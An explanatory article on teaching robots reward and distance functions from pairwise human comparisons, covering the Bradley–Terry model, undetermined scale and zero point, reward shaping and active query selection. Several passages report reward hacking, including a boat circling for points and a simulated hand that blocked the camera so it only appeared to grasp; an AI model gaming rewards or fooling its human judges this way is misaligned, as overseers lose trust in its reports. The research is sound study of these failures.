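# Learning reward and distance functions for robots from pairwise human comparisons

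## Why robots are taught by comparison

Preference-based reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which people tell a robot what they want by repeatedly choosing the better of two options. The options may be short videos of the robot moving or pictures of a half-finished task. A program fits a function to these choices, and the robot learns from that function much as it would from a goal that an engineer had written in code. The approach belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible.

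One of the tasks in the Farama Foundation's *Franka Kitchen*, a simulated kitchen that researchers use as a standard test, is to open a microwave door with a robot arm. The state is a description of the scene at one instant, here 59 numbers giving the positions and velocities of the arm's joints and of the movable objects in the kitchen. Only two of these numbers, the door's angle and how fast it is turning, concern the microwave. The action is what the robot does next, here seven velocities for the arm's joints and two for the gripper's fingers. An attempt lasts up to 280 steps, and its sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose an action in each state.

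That leaves the reward function, r, which gives a number to each state or to each pair of state and action. The score of a whole trajectory is usually the sum over its steps:

R(trajectory) = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

A reinforcement learning algorithm runs the policy, finds which actions led to high total reward, and makes those actions more likely. A policy that starts with random movements can become very skilled this way. But the reward is the algorithm's only information about the task, so an error in the reward leads the robot to learn the wrong behavior.

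### Why the reward is hard to write

The obvious reward for the microwave task is one point when the door is open and nothing otherwise, and Franka Kitchen uses this reward. But an untrained arm moving at random for 280 steps will almost never open the door. When every attempt scores zero, the algorithm has no way to rank them. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) describe training on such "sparse" rewards as "largely devoid of learning signals". In their simulated tasks, a standard algorithm given only the success reward did not learn to move toward the goal at all.

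So engineers add points for progress. For a kitchen task that includes opening a microwave, Torne and colleagues wrote a reward in stages. During the microwave stage, it subtracts the distance from the arm to the door's hinge, the gap between the door's current and target angles, and a fixed amount that is removed once the door is open. Each term is a guess about what counts as progress, and guesses need revising. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight teams that described how they designed their rewards for self-driving cars had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

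A detailed reward also gives the algorithm more to exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts, retells the best-known case, which involved a boat-racing video game in 2016. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, and the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The trained boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there endlessly, on fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race but scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

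The problem remained ten years later. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined policies for simulated humanoid robots on a public benchmark with ready-made rewards for walking and crawling. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward, and both human raters judged all nine unnatural. To test whether the training algorithm was to blame, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one hopping while facing backwards and one rocking in place. These earned about as much, which pointed to a fault in the reward itself. In another task, a robot that had to scratch a patient's itching arm scored well even though it pressed at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study had only two raters, both of them authors, but a failure as obvious as rocking in place does not need a large panel to confirm it.

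The same study covers the main alternative to writing rewards by hand, which is to have a language model write them. The model proposes reward code, a policy trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the result. Rewards made this way often outperform human-written ones by a wide margin. Someone or something must still judge which of the resulting behaviours is better, and some of these systems ask people to compare them. For robot arms, *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes detailed hand-made rewards as laborious to design and prone to fail when the objects or surroundings change.

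### Showing, scoring and comparing

A person who cannot write a reward can show the robot what to do, score its attempts, or compare them.

A person can show a robot what to do by demonstrating the task, usually by steering the arm by remote control. If the demonstration is good, an algorithm can copy it directly or infer a reward that would explain it. Bıyık's Stanford thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), gives several reasons why demonstrations are often inadequate. Steering an arm with many joints is difficult, so a demonstration reflects the person's skill with the controls as well as what they want. People also make poor decisions in risky situations, and a robot that copies them will make the same ones. Nor do people always want a robot to behave as they do. In one driving study that Bıyık cites, they preferred an autonomous car that drove more timidly than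 they did. Some robots can hardly be steered at all, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of robots with many joints and a shape very unlike a human's. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) adds that, for such robots, it is also hard to judge whether any single action was good, and more natural to ask which of several behaviours a person prefers.

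Demonstrations are still useful, but someone must be able to do the task at least once. Yang and colleagues turn videos of experts into rewards, and *RARM* (2026) describes a reward that needs only one reference demonstration.

Scoring requires less of the person, who watches an attempt and gives it, say, six out of ten. But it is hard to know what a six means. Bıyık's lecture slides, *Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate the problem with a patch of colour. Two people, or one person on two days, may well give different answers to "How dark is this blue?", but "Which blue is darker?" is easy to answer. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for simulated robot movement.

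That last finding is a report of experience rather than a measured result. Christiano and colleagues did run a related experiment with a simulated annotator, a program that answers from a known reward. They trained one model on its comparisons and another on the exact reward totals. On the robot tasks the comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On video games neither was consistently better. This shows that comparisons can be easier for the *network* to learn from, which is a separate advantage from being easier for people to give. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two people's scores for whether a robot had completed its task correlated at 0.83, but their scores for how naturally it had moved correlated at only 0.54. People's scores do seem to agree less when the quality is vague, but nobody checked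 whether these two raters would have agreed more on comparisons.

Comparisons are also quick. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired took three to five seconds to compare two clips, each one or two seconds long. At that rate, 700 comparisons, the number used for most of their simulated robots, take less than an hour.

### What a comparison costs

The drawback of comparisons is that each answer provides little information. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so 700 answers carry at most 700 bits, or fewer than 90 bytes. A single demonstration of the microwave task, by contrast, can supply nine velocities at each of up to 280 steps.

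Even one bit is the best case. It requires that both answers were equally likely beforehand and that the annotator is never wrong. Bıyık's slides work through an example with a coin toss and an informant who lies 5 per cent of the time. Before asking, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards the listener is 95 per cent sure, which leaves

0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

so the answer was worth about 0.71. And if one clip is so obviously better that everybody could have predicted the choice, the answer is worth next to nothing. That is why so much of the research concerns which pair to show next.

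Replacing a written reward with human judgement removes the errors of the person who wrote the reward, but it introduces errors by the people judging the robot. In one experiment by Christiano and colleagues, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it through a single camera. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual depth cues.

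### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a program needs a rule that connects the scores it is trying to find with the choices people make. Almost all the work on robots uses the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two items, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. As A pulls ahead the probability climbs towards one along an S-shaped curve, the logistic function.

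The idea is much older than robot learning. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person who compares two things perceives each with some random error, and picks whichever seems greater at that moment. With errors that follow the bell curve, this gives an S-shaped curve almost the same as the logistic one. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their version in 1952, as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Then in 1959 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same rule from an axiom: the odds of choosing one item over another should not depend on what else is on offer. It follows from the axiom that each item has some positive weight v, and that

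P(A over B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B))

Writing each weight as v = exp(r) and dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(A)) gives the Bradley–Terry formula. People don't always follow Luce's axiom. In Bıyık's example, adding a larger cup to a coffee shop's menu can change which of the old sizes customers choose. This is less of a concern when people are only ever shown two clips at a time.

Suppose now that clip A shows the gripper hooking the microwave's handle and pulling the door halfway, while in clip B it hovers near the handle. Christiano and colleagues take the score of a clip to be the sum of the rewards at its steps. Say the current network gives A a total of 2.0 and B a total of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and

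P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82

The network therefore expects about four people in five to choose A. Training compares this forecast with the actual answer through a loss, a number that measures how wrong the forecast was:

loss = −Σ log P(chosen over rejected)

where the sum runs over all the comparisons collected so far. If the annotator picks A, this pair adds 0.20 to the loss. If the annotator picks B, it adds 1.70. The training procedure then changes the network's weights to bring the total down, and it pushes harder on the surprises: the push on the gap between the two scores is proportional to one minus the probability of the answer given, so 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. When an annotator calls two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues count the answer as half a vote for each. They discard pairs that the annotator cannot compare.

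Each answer applies to a whole clip, but the network must produce a reward for every step in it. The answer doesn't show whether the hooking or the pulling made the person prefer the clip, so the network has to infer this from many clips that share some movements and differ in others. The formula has two further limits. It uses only the difference between scores, so the answers fix neither a zero point nor a natural unit for r. It also treats a wrong answer as extremely unlikely when that difference is large, although people sometimes press the wrong button.

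### Reward and distance

The same machinery can learn two different kinds of function, depending on the question. Ask which of two clips is better, and the result is a reward function, a score for what is good. Ask which of two states is closer to a given goal, and the result is a distance function d(s, g), a score for how far state s is from goal g. Since a lower distance is better, the sign turns round:

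P(s₁ closer than s₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(d(s₁, g) − d(s₂, g)))

This "distance" need not be physical. A half-open door with the arm well away from it may be closer to the goal than a shut door with the gripper on its handle.

The distance function takes the goal as an input, so one network can serve for both opening the microwave and moving the kettle. But it doesn't account for how the robot reaches the goal. A robot that eases the door open and one that wrenches it open may finish in the same state, and so at the same distance from the goal. A reward function learned from clips can tell them apart if the annotators can see the difference and care about it. In the case of the robot that scratched an arm with 3 kilonewtons, the problem was entirely in how it moved.

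Researchers usually use the learned function as the reward and train the policy to maximise it. Any error in the function then becomes part of the objective, and training often produces policies that exploit such errors. Torne and colleagues point out that a reward has two separable roles, determining which behaviour is best and guiding exploration. They use the learned function only to guide exploration. The robot uses it to pick promising states among those it has already reached, then returns to them and tries random actions from there. The policy itself learns by hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the robot reached as if it had been the goal, and so needs no human answers. An error in the distance function can therefore waste time on unhelpful exploration, but it doesn't change the goal the policy is trained to reach.

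One of their experiments used the staged kitchen reward described above in two ways, as a reward for a standard algorithm to maximise and as the source of simulated answers that guided exploration. After training, the average distance left to the goal over four runs was 2.84 with maximisation and 0.67 with guidance. The two set-ups also used different algorithms to train their policies, so the difference cannot all be attributed to guidance. Still, the rough reward was good enough to guide exploration, even though it worked poorly as an objective to maximise.

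## What comparisons leave undetermined: the unit and the zero point

Suppose that people watching three clips of a robot prefer A to B 75 per cent of the time, and B to C 75 per cent of the time. Odds of 75 to 25 are 3 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so each gap is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A must then score 2.20 more than C, which gives

P(A over C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2.20)) ≈ 0.90

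The model thus predicts a percentage for a pair that nobody has compared, and the prediction can be wrong. If people chose A over C only 80 per cent of the time, the gap between their scores would be ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and no three scores would reproduce all three percentages. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), exact Bradley–Terry scores exist only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop, such as A to B, B to C and C back to A. Annotators who attend more closely to some differences than to others will generally violate this condition, but researchers usually fit the model anyway.

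Even when the percentages pass the test, they don't determine a unique set of scores. Scores of 2.2, 1.1 and 0 reproduce them, and so do 102.2, 101.1 and 100, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, gives the condition under which adding the same number to every score is the only change that preserves the percentages, which is that some chain of comparisons must link every item to every other. One convention, such as making the scores sum to zero, then fixes every score.

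If annotators compare microwave clips only with microwave clips, and kettle clips only with kettle clips, no such chain connects the two groups. Each group then has its own arbitrary constant, as a proof in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) implies. A neural network will still produce scores for both groups, but the annotators' answers provide no basis for comparing scores across them. *ResponseRank* (2025) reaches the same practical conclusion, that learned scores are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect.

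### The unit and the annotator's consistency

The gap of 1.10 looks like a measurement, but it depends on an assumption about how consistent the annotator is. The fuller formula has a coefficient β for this:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

An annotator with a very high β almost always picks the higher-scoring item, and one with a β of zero chooses at random. The usual formula sets β to 1, but only the product of β and the score gap affects the probability. With a β of 1 and a gap of 1.1, an annotator chooses A 75 per cent of the time. Halving β to 0.5 and doubling the gap to 2.2 gives the same probability, so more answers to the same kind of question cannot separate the two explanations. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes the scale by convention, requiring the weights in its reward to add up to 1.

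Comparisons from several annotators who share the same preferences also reveal how consistent each is relative to the others. If Ann chooses A over B 75 per cent of the time and Ben does so 63.4 per cent of the time, their log odds are 1.10 and 0.55, so Ann's β is twice Ben's. The factor common to both remains unknown. Some methods also allow a negative β, for an annotator who systematically answers backwards, which makes the direction of the reward ambiguous too. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Its method starts with the same positive β for every annotator, so that a reliable majority gives the learned reward the right sign.

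To measure β, researchers need a case where they already know the reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proposes a calibration phase in which people answer according to a reward function the experimenter gives them. Their departures from it show how consistent they are. This method relies on the substantial assumption that people are as consistent about somebody else's goal as about their own.

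The unit doesn't matter if the robot only has to maximise the learned reward, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. It matters as soon as an engineer adds another term to the reward. Suppose annotators prefer a fast motion to a slow one 75 per cent of the time. Depending on the unit, the same answers fit a reward gap of 1.1 or 2.2. If the engineer then subtracts 1.5 from the fast motion's reward for wear on the motors, the slow motion scores 0.4 higher with the first gap, and the fast motion scores 0.7 higher with the second.

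### Answers that never vary

The gaps in these examples could be estimated because the answers disagreed. If everyone always gives the same answer, the data no longer determine the size of the gap. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, considers a player who beats another five times out of five. The loss on those five results is 0.63 with a gap of 2, 0.03 with a gap of 5 and 0.0002 with a gap of 10. Every increase in the gap improves the fit, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

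Regularisation, an extra term that discourages extreme values, stops this growth. In one version that Glickman describes, the program credits each player with a small number δ of imaginary wins over the other. The gap then becomes

gap = ln((5 + δ) / δ)

Adding half an imaginary win to each side (δ = 0.5) gives a score gap of 2.4, while adding a hundredth (δ = 0.01) gives 6.2. Both gaps are finite and look reasonable, but they differ only because the programmer chose a different δ. A penalty on the squares of the scores has a similar effect, and the programmer must choose its strength too.

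A ranking that doesn't show how much better one clip is than another is enough to pick the best clip, but not to decide whether to take a risk. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that has equal chances of losing 10 and of winning some amount. On average, the risky action gains 0.5 if the win is worth 11 and loses 0.5 if it is worth 9. In both cases, an annotator who never errs ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, so a robot can't learn from the ranking whether to take the risk.

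An annotator whose mistakes become rarer as the gap between two options grows is therefore more informative than one who never makes mistakes, because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart the options are. In practice, this rate is hard to measure when the gap is large. With a β of 1, the annotator would wrongly prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 8,100 answers if the win is worth 9, and once in 60,000 if it is worth 11. Nobody will collect enough answers to see that difference directly, so large gaps have to be estimated from chains of smaller ones, such as the two gaps of 1.10 above.

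### When a lost constant changes what the robot does

Adding a constant to the reward at every step may cause problems, even though adding one to every clip's total score is harmless. If two clips are both 25 steps long, an extra 0.2 per step adds 5 to each total and cancels out of the comparison. But whole attempts at a task often differ in length, since an attempt usually ends when the robot succeeds, so the extra 0.2 per step adds more to the totals of longer attempts.

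Take a reward of −0.1 at every step, plus 5 when the microwave door opens and the episode ends. A robot that opens the door in 10 steps earns 10 × (−0.1) + 5 = 4. One that loiters for 100 steps without opening it earns −10. Now add 0.2 to every step:

| | Original reward | With 0.2 added per step |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the door in 10 steps | 4 | 6 |
| Loiters for 100 steps | −10 | 10 |

Adding a large enough constant to the reward at every step can make loitering yield more total reward than finishing, although the original and shifted rewards predict exactly the same answers about clips of equal length. If a fall ends the episode, subtracting a constant can make each step's reward so negative that the robot does best to fall over at once.

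Knox and colleagues encountered this problem with human answers. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, is penalized for each move, and ends the episode by reaching its destination or hitting a sheep. At first, both segments in each pair contained the same number of moves before the episode ended, if it did. The usual model, which adds up the rewards in a segment, learned a reward from 1,437 answers about such pairs. The best policy for that reward scored −12.7, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1.

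The researchers then added pairs in which a segment ended early, and set the reward for all time after the end to zero. In such a pair, the annotator compares making an extra move with making none, so the answer gives information about the constant. They also added pairs in which only one segment reached an ending. With these additions, the usual model learned near-optimal policies even from a tenth of the full set of 1,812 answers. Performance dropped severely when the early endings were removed.

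A different model of choice avoided this problem and scored 0.999 with the original 1,437 answers. It assumes that people judge a segment by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Adding a constant to the reward at each step can change which behaviour is best, so under this model it can also change the predicted answers. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers of this kind determine the set of best policies. However, the method has to estimate the best policy repeatedly while it learns the reward, and it assumes that annotators can recognise good behaviour.

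A follow-up by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, gives a way to predict the effect of using a learned advantage function as a reward. The prediction depends on loops, which are sequences of steps that return the robot to the state where it began. If any loop has a positive total, the robot can gain by repeating it forever, so with no time limit the best policy never ends the episode. If every loop has a negative total, the best policy ends the episode. Knox and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds with simulated annotators who judged by regret. In 1,080 runs, they compared maximising the learned function as a reward with taking the highest-scoring action at each step. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which did better in 73 of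 them. Including steps after the end of an episode reduced the bias towards or against finishing but did not remove it.

Giving every episode the same length also removes the problem, because the constant then adds the same total to each one. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, and many others have since. A robot that finishes its task early must then keep receiving some reward until the episode ends, and someone has to decide what that reward should be.

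### Distances to different goals

A learned distance has a separate zero point for each goal. When annotators judge both states against the same goal g, the model uses only the difference d(s₁, g) − d(s₂, g). Any amount h(g) that depends on the goal alone cancels:

(d(s₁, g) + h(g)) − (d(s₂, g) + h(g)) = d(s₁, g) − d(s₂, g)

If the network outputs a distance of 3 to the goal of an open microwave and 5 to the goal of a moved kettle, the microwave task isn't necessarily closer to done. An engineer also can't safely treat every task as finished when its distance is below 0.5. The unit may differ between goals if annotators find some goals harder to judge than others.

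One could try to link the goals by asking people whether one state is closer to the open microwave than another state is to the moved kettle. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, avoid such questions because people find it hard to compare the absolute sizes of two unrelated distances. They ask only which of two objects is closer to a third. Each answer helps rank objects by their distance from that third object. They also assume that all the objects are points in a Euclidean space with few dimensions, so the rankings constrain each point's position more tightly as the number of objects grows. This assumption links the rankings, but a network that takes a state and a goal as inputs need not satisfy it.

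The answers don't force d(s, g) to equal d(g, s). For robots the two should often differ, since knocking over a stack of blocks takes one push and rebuilding it takes many careful movements. It is a bigger problem that the answers don't enforce the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a route through another state. Suppose the robot is 4 from the goal and 2 from an intermediate state w, which is 3 from the goal. The direct route is shorter, 4 against 5. Now subtract 2 from every distance *to w*. No answer changes, but the route through w now appears to have length 0 + 3 = 3. A program that plans by adding up the legs of a journey would wrongly prefer it to the direct route.

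The same offset can cause loitering if the negative distance serves as the reward at each step. With distances between 0 and 10, every step spent short of the goal gives a negative reward, so the robot loses less by arriving sooner. Subtracting 12 from every distance turns the rewards into values between 2 and 12, and the robot can then collect more by staying just short of the goal. Rewarding the *decrease* in distance at each step avoids this, because the offset cancels when the new distance is subtracted from the old one. The offset also cancels when a program picks the state closest to a given goal, as Torne and colleagues do with their distance function to guide exploration.

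### What the theorems establish

Rewarding a decrease in distance is a case of potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. Give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is at most 1. The algorithm multiplies a reward by γ once for each step of delay. The potential is zero once the episode has ended. If γ is 1 and the microwave's handle has a potential of 0.3, the robot gains 0.3 on reaching the handle and loses 0.3 on leaving it, so going back and forth earns nothing. Over a whole episode, the intermediate terms cancel and only the starting state's potential remains. Ng and colleagues proved that this change never alters which policies are best.

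Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited comparisons can determine about a reward when β is known. If annotators compare whole attempts, their answers leave potential shaping undetermined as long as every starting state has the same potential, because the shaping then changes both totals by the same amount. Short clips can start and end anywhere, so shaping affects the answers about them. With clips of every length, the answers determine the reward for every possible step.

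That last result is consistent with the loitering example because the theorem allows comparisons between clips of different lengths, including between one step and an empty clip, and these fix the zero point. The theorem also assumes that the reward after an episode ends is zero, the same assumption that made the usual model work in the delivery game. Skalse and colleagues left open what happens when the clips have a minimum or maximum length. The table combines their results with those of Knox and colleagues.

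| What annotators compare | What remains undetermined | Do the answers settle the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of every length, with Bradley–Terry errors | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Whole attempts, with Bradley–Terry errors | Potential shaping, and rewards for steps the robot can never reach | Yes |
| Clips of one fixed length, with Bradley–Terry errors | At least a constant per step | Not if attempts can end early |
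| Clips of every length, without errors | At least the unit, and in some tasks everything but the order and the sign | Not always, for instance when outcomes depend on chance |

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that choice probabilities give the difference between any two totals, and so every total up to one constant, but not necessarily the reward at each step. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that potential shaping and rescaling of the step rewards correspond exactly to changing the zero point and the unit of the totals, respectively. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations also leave potential shaping undetermined, along with the rewards on paths the demonstrator never takes.

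These theorems assume unlimited answers from people who follow the model exactly. The "yes" entries in the table also hold only for the environment where the learning took place. A step that is impossible in a simulator may be possible on the real robot, and the answers do not constrain the reward for that step.

### Normalising, anchoring and ranking

The simplest remedy is to normalise the scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. Christiano and colleagues normalised their learned rewards in 2017, and some methods that judge attempts on several criteria normalise the scores for each criterion before adding them up. Glickman describes another convention, which adds a "phantom player" with a fixed score of zero and gives every real player a fraction of a win and a fraction of a loss against it.

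Normalising makes the numbers manageable and can change behaviour a great deal, but it adds no information about what people want. *ProRL* (2026) describes a program that learns to make sequences of recommendations. When rewards were positive on average, the program learned to make the longest sequences allowed. Subtracting the average reward per step removed that incentive, while an offset chosen by hand worked only within a very narrow range. Even then, a robot could find a state with above-average reward and stay there. Knox and colleagues complain that earlier researchers set the constant by normalising, limiting the network's output or penalising large weights, without discussing what this assumed about people's wishes.

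Anchoring supplies the missing information by tying some scores to absolute judgements. Bıyık describes methods in which people label each trajectory "Bad", "Neutral" or "Good" as well as comparing it with another, and others in which they use a slider to show how strongly they prefer one of the two. A neutral label can supply a zero point. The slider can show that one gap between scores is larger than another, even when the person would always make the same choice in each comparison. Some recent general-purpose reward models anchor their scores to labels of progress through the task.

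Two anchors can be enough to recover both the zero point and the unit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves this for a model in which each item's perceived quality follows a bell curve. Suppose we set the threshold for "acceptable" at 0 and the threshold for "good" at 1, and people judge an attempt acceptable 90 per cent of the time and good half the time. Its average score must then be 1. Since 90 per cent of a bell curve lies above the point 1.28 standard deviations below its average, the standard deviation must be 1/1.28 ≈ 0.78. The drawback is that people must make absolute judgements, which comparisons were meant to avoid, and must mean the same thing by "good" each time.

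The remaining option is to use only the ranking. A program can keep the best of several attempts, or return to whichever state is closest to the current goal, without knowing the zero point or the unit. It can do this even when perfectly consistent answers make the gaps between scores grow without limit, because stretching the scores doesn't change their order. But a robot that has only a ranking cannot add up rewards over a long task, or decide whether a likely small gain is worth a small chance of breaking something.

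## 2011 to 2020: robots that choose which two motions to show a person

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, so a program that chooses its pairs carelessly can learn little from most of a person's answers. Comparisons were first used in robot learning in 2011, when Akrour and colleagues asked an expert to compare long demonstrations of a robot's behaviour. That year Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues also trained policies on rankings of actions, but they computed the rankings from a known reward instead of asking a person. Fürnkranz and colleagues published a formal framework for the field in 2012. The same year, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, used pairs of short clips that start from the same state, most of them only ten to twenty steps long. Their program estimated how likely each policy was to be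 the one the expert had in mind, and used those estimates to choose pairs. In a task where an underpowered car must escape a valley, a simulated expert had to answer more than 500 random questions to match the result of 50 chosen ones, because many random pairs looked almost the same. In a task where a two-link robot swings itself upright, 25 random questions were enough, and choosing them hardly helped.

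### A reward built from a few features

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied the idea to driving, and learned a reward instead of a policy. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral dissertation, explains the method in full. A programmer first lists the features that might matter to a driver. Sadigh used five, covering the edges of the road, the lane, speed, heading and closeness to another car. The program adds up each feature over a trajectory to get a total Φ, and the reward is a weighted sum of the totals:

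R(trajectory) = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + w₅Φ₅

Five weights now stand for everything the person wants. The program doesn't settle on one set of weights. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible set, and at the start it treats all weight vectors of length 1 or less as equally likely. The limit on length fixes the arbitrary unit, though it also caps how consistent the model expects the person to be. The program then shows two ways of driving through the same scene, with the other car making the same moves in both. After the person chooses, it updates the belief in each weight vector w:

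belief after ∝ belief before × P(answer given w)

The probability on the right comes from the Bradley–Terry model. The program then uses the new belief to choose the next pair.

A simple example has two features, speed and distance from the next car, each measured in units of its typical variation. Each possible driver is a point (w₁, w₂) in a disc of radius 1, where w₁ is the weight on speed and w₂ is the weight on distance. Clip A is 2 units faster than clip B but passes 2 units closer to the other car, so A scores 2w₁ − 2w₂ more than B. If the person picks B and never makes mistakes, w₂ must be larger than w₁, which rules out half the disc. If clip A in the next pair is both faster and farther from the other car, by equal amounts, and the person picks A, half of the remaining region is ruled out. If the third pair differs only in speed and the person picks the faster clip, the remaining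 eighth of the disc contains the drivers who like speed but value distance more.

Real people make mistakes, so the program lowers its belief in the weights that fit an answer badly, but doesn't discard them. Here is the effect of the first answer on three possible drivers, if the program initially considers only these three and believes in them equally:

| Weights (speed, distance) | Belief before | Chance of picking B | Belief after |
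|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| (0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

Sadigh tested the method on people, starting from the same reference belief for everyone and asking each person ten questions. The participants preferred driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study didn't show that the method could capture personal taste. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the features and the simulator. Ten answers may also have been too few to move the weights far from the shared starting point.

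### Removing volume, and doing it in batches

Sadigh and colleagues chose pairs by "volume removal". The program's belief can be pictured as a hill standing on the disc. Each answer multiplies the height at every point by a number below one, so the hill loses volume. The program looks for the pair whose less helpful answer would remove the most volume. Sadigh proves in the dissertation that this is equivalent to seeking the pair for which the program's forecast of the answer is closest to 50–50. Sadigh also proves that picking the best pair at each step, without planning ahead, removes at least 95 per cent as much volume as the best possible strategy when given three times as many questions.

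Searching for each pair is slow, however. In Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, it took an average of 79 seconds per question in the driving task and 189 seconds for a simulated swimming robot. Bıyık and Sadigh cut this to 4 to 6 seconds by choosing ten pairs at once from a pre-generated pool of 500,000. The ten highest-scoring pairs may be nearly identical, so their best method starts with 200 high-scoring pairs, finds the two most alike, drops the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain.

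The drawback is that the program can't use the first answer in a batch to choose the second question. In the simplest simulated system, batches needed more questions than choosing pairs one at a time. But the one-at-a-time method did worse in lunar-landing and ball-tossing tasks, perhaps because its search got stuck on poor pairs. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that the timing comparison isn't entirely fair, since only the batch methods used the ready-made pool.

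They also recruited ten people, who answered 150 questions in the driving and ball-tossing tasks. About 70 answers were enough to learn safe and sensible steering at a fixed speed, and about 100 were enough to learn reasonable tossing. Most participants wanted the same kind of driving, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses. In the tossing task, participants disagreed about which of two baskets to aim for, and the learned weights reflected this.

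### Questions a person can answer

The program may forecast a 50–50 choice between two clips because it has too little information about what the person wants, even though the person would answer without hesitation, or because the clips are so alike that anyone would be guessing. Volume removal gives both kinds of pair the same score. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal splits the range in the middle and has the person choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which look identical.

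They also prove that showing the same clip twice is an optimal question under this rule. Either answer halves the belief in every set of weights, which removes half the volume but leaves the proportions unchanged, so the program learns nothing. Sadigh's guarantee is therefore sound, but it is about the wrong quantity. Volume removal had worked in earlier studies because the search usually failed to find this useless optimum and settled on a more informative pair.

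The remedy that Bıyık and colleagues propose is to choose the pair with the highest information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w)

H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer. The second is high when people themselves would be unsure, and it counts against the pair. With the three drivers from the table above, equally believed in, the two rules score three possible questions as follows:

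| Pair shown | Forecast for A | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same clip twice | 50% | half | 0 bits |
| A is 2 units faster and 2 closer | 50% | half | 0.32 bits |
| A is 6 units faster and 6 closer | 50% | half | 0.65 bits |

In the middle row, the drivers' own uncertainties are 0.53, 1 and 0.53 bits, which average 0.68 and leave 0.32 bits. In the last row, the driver who cares only about speed and the one who cares only about distance are both almost certain of their answers, so the question separates them much better.

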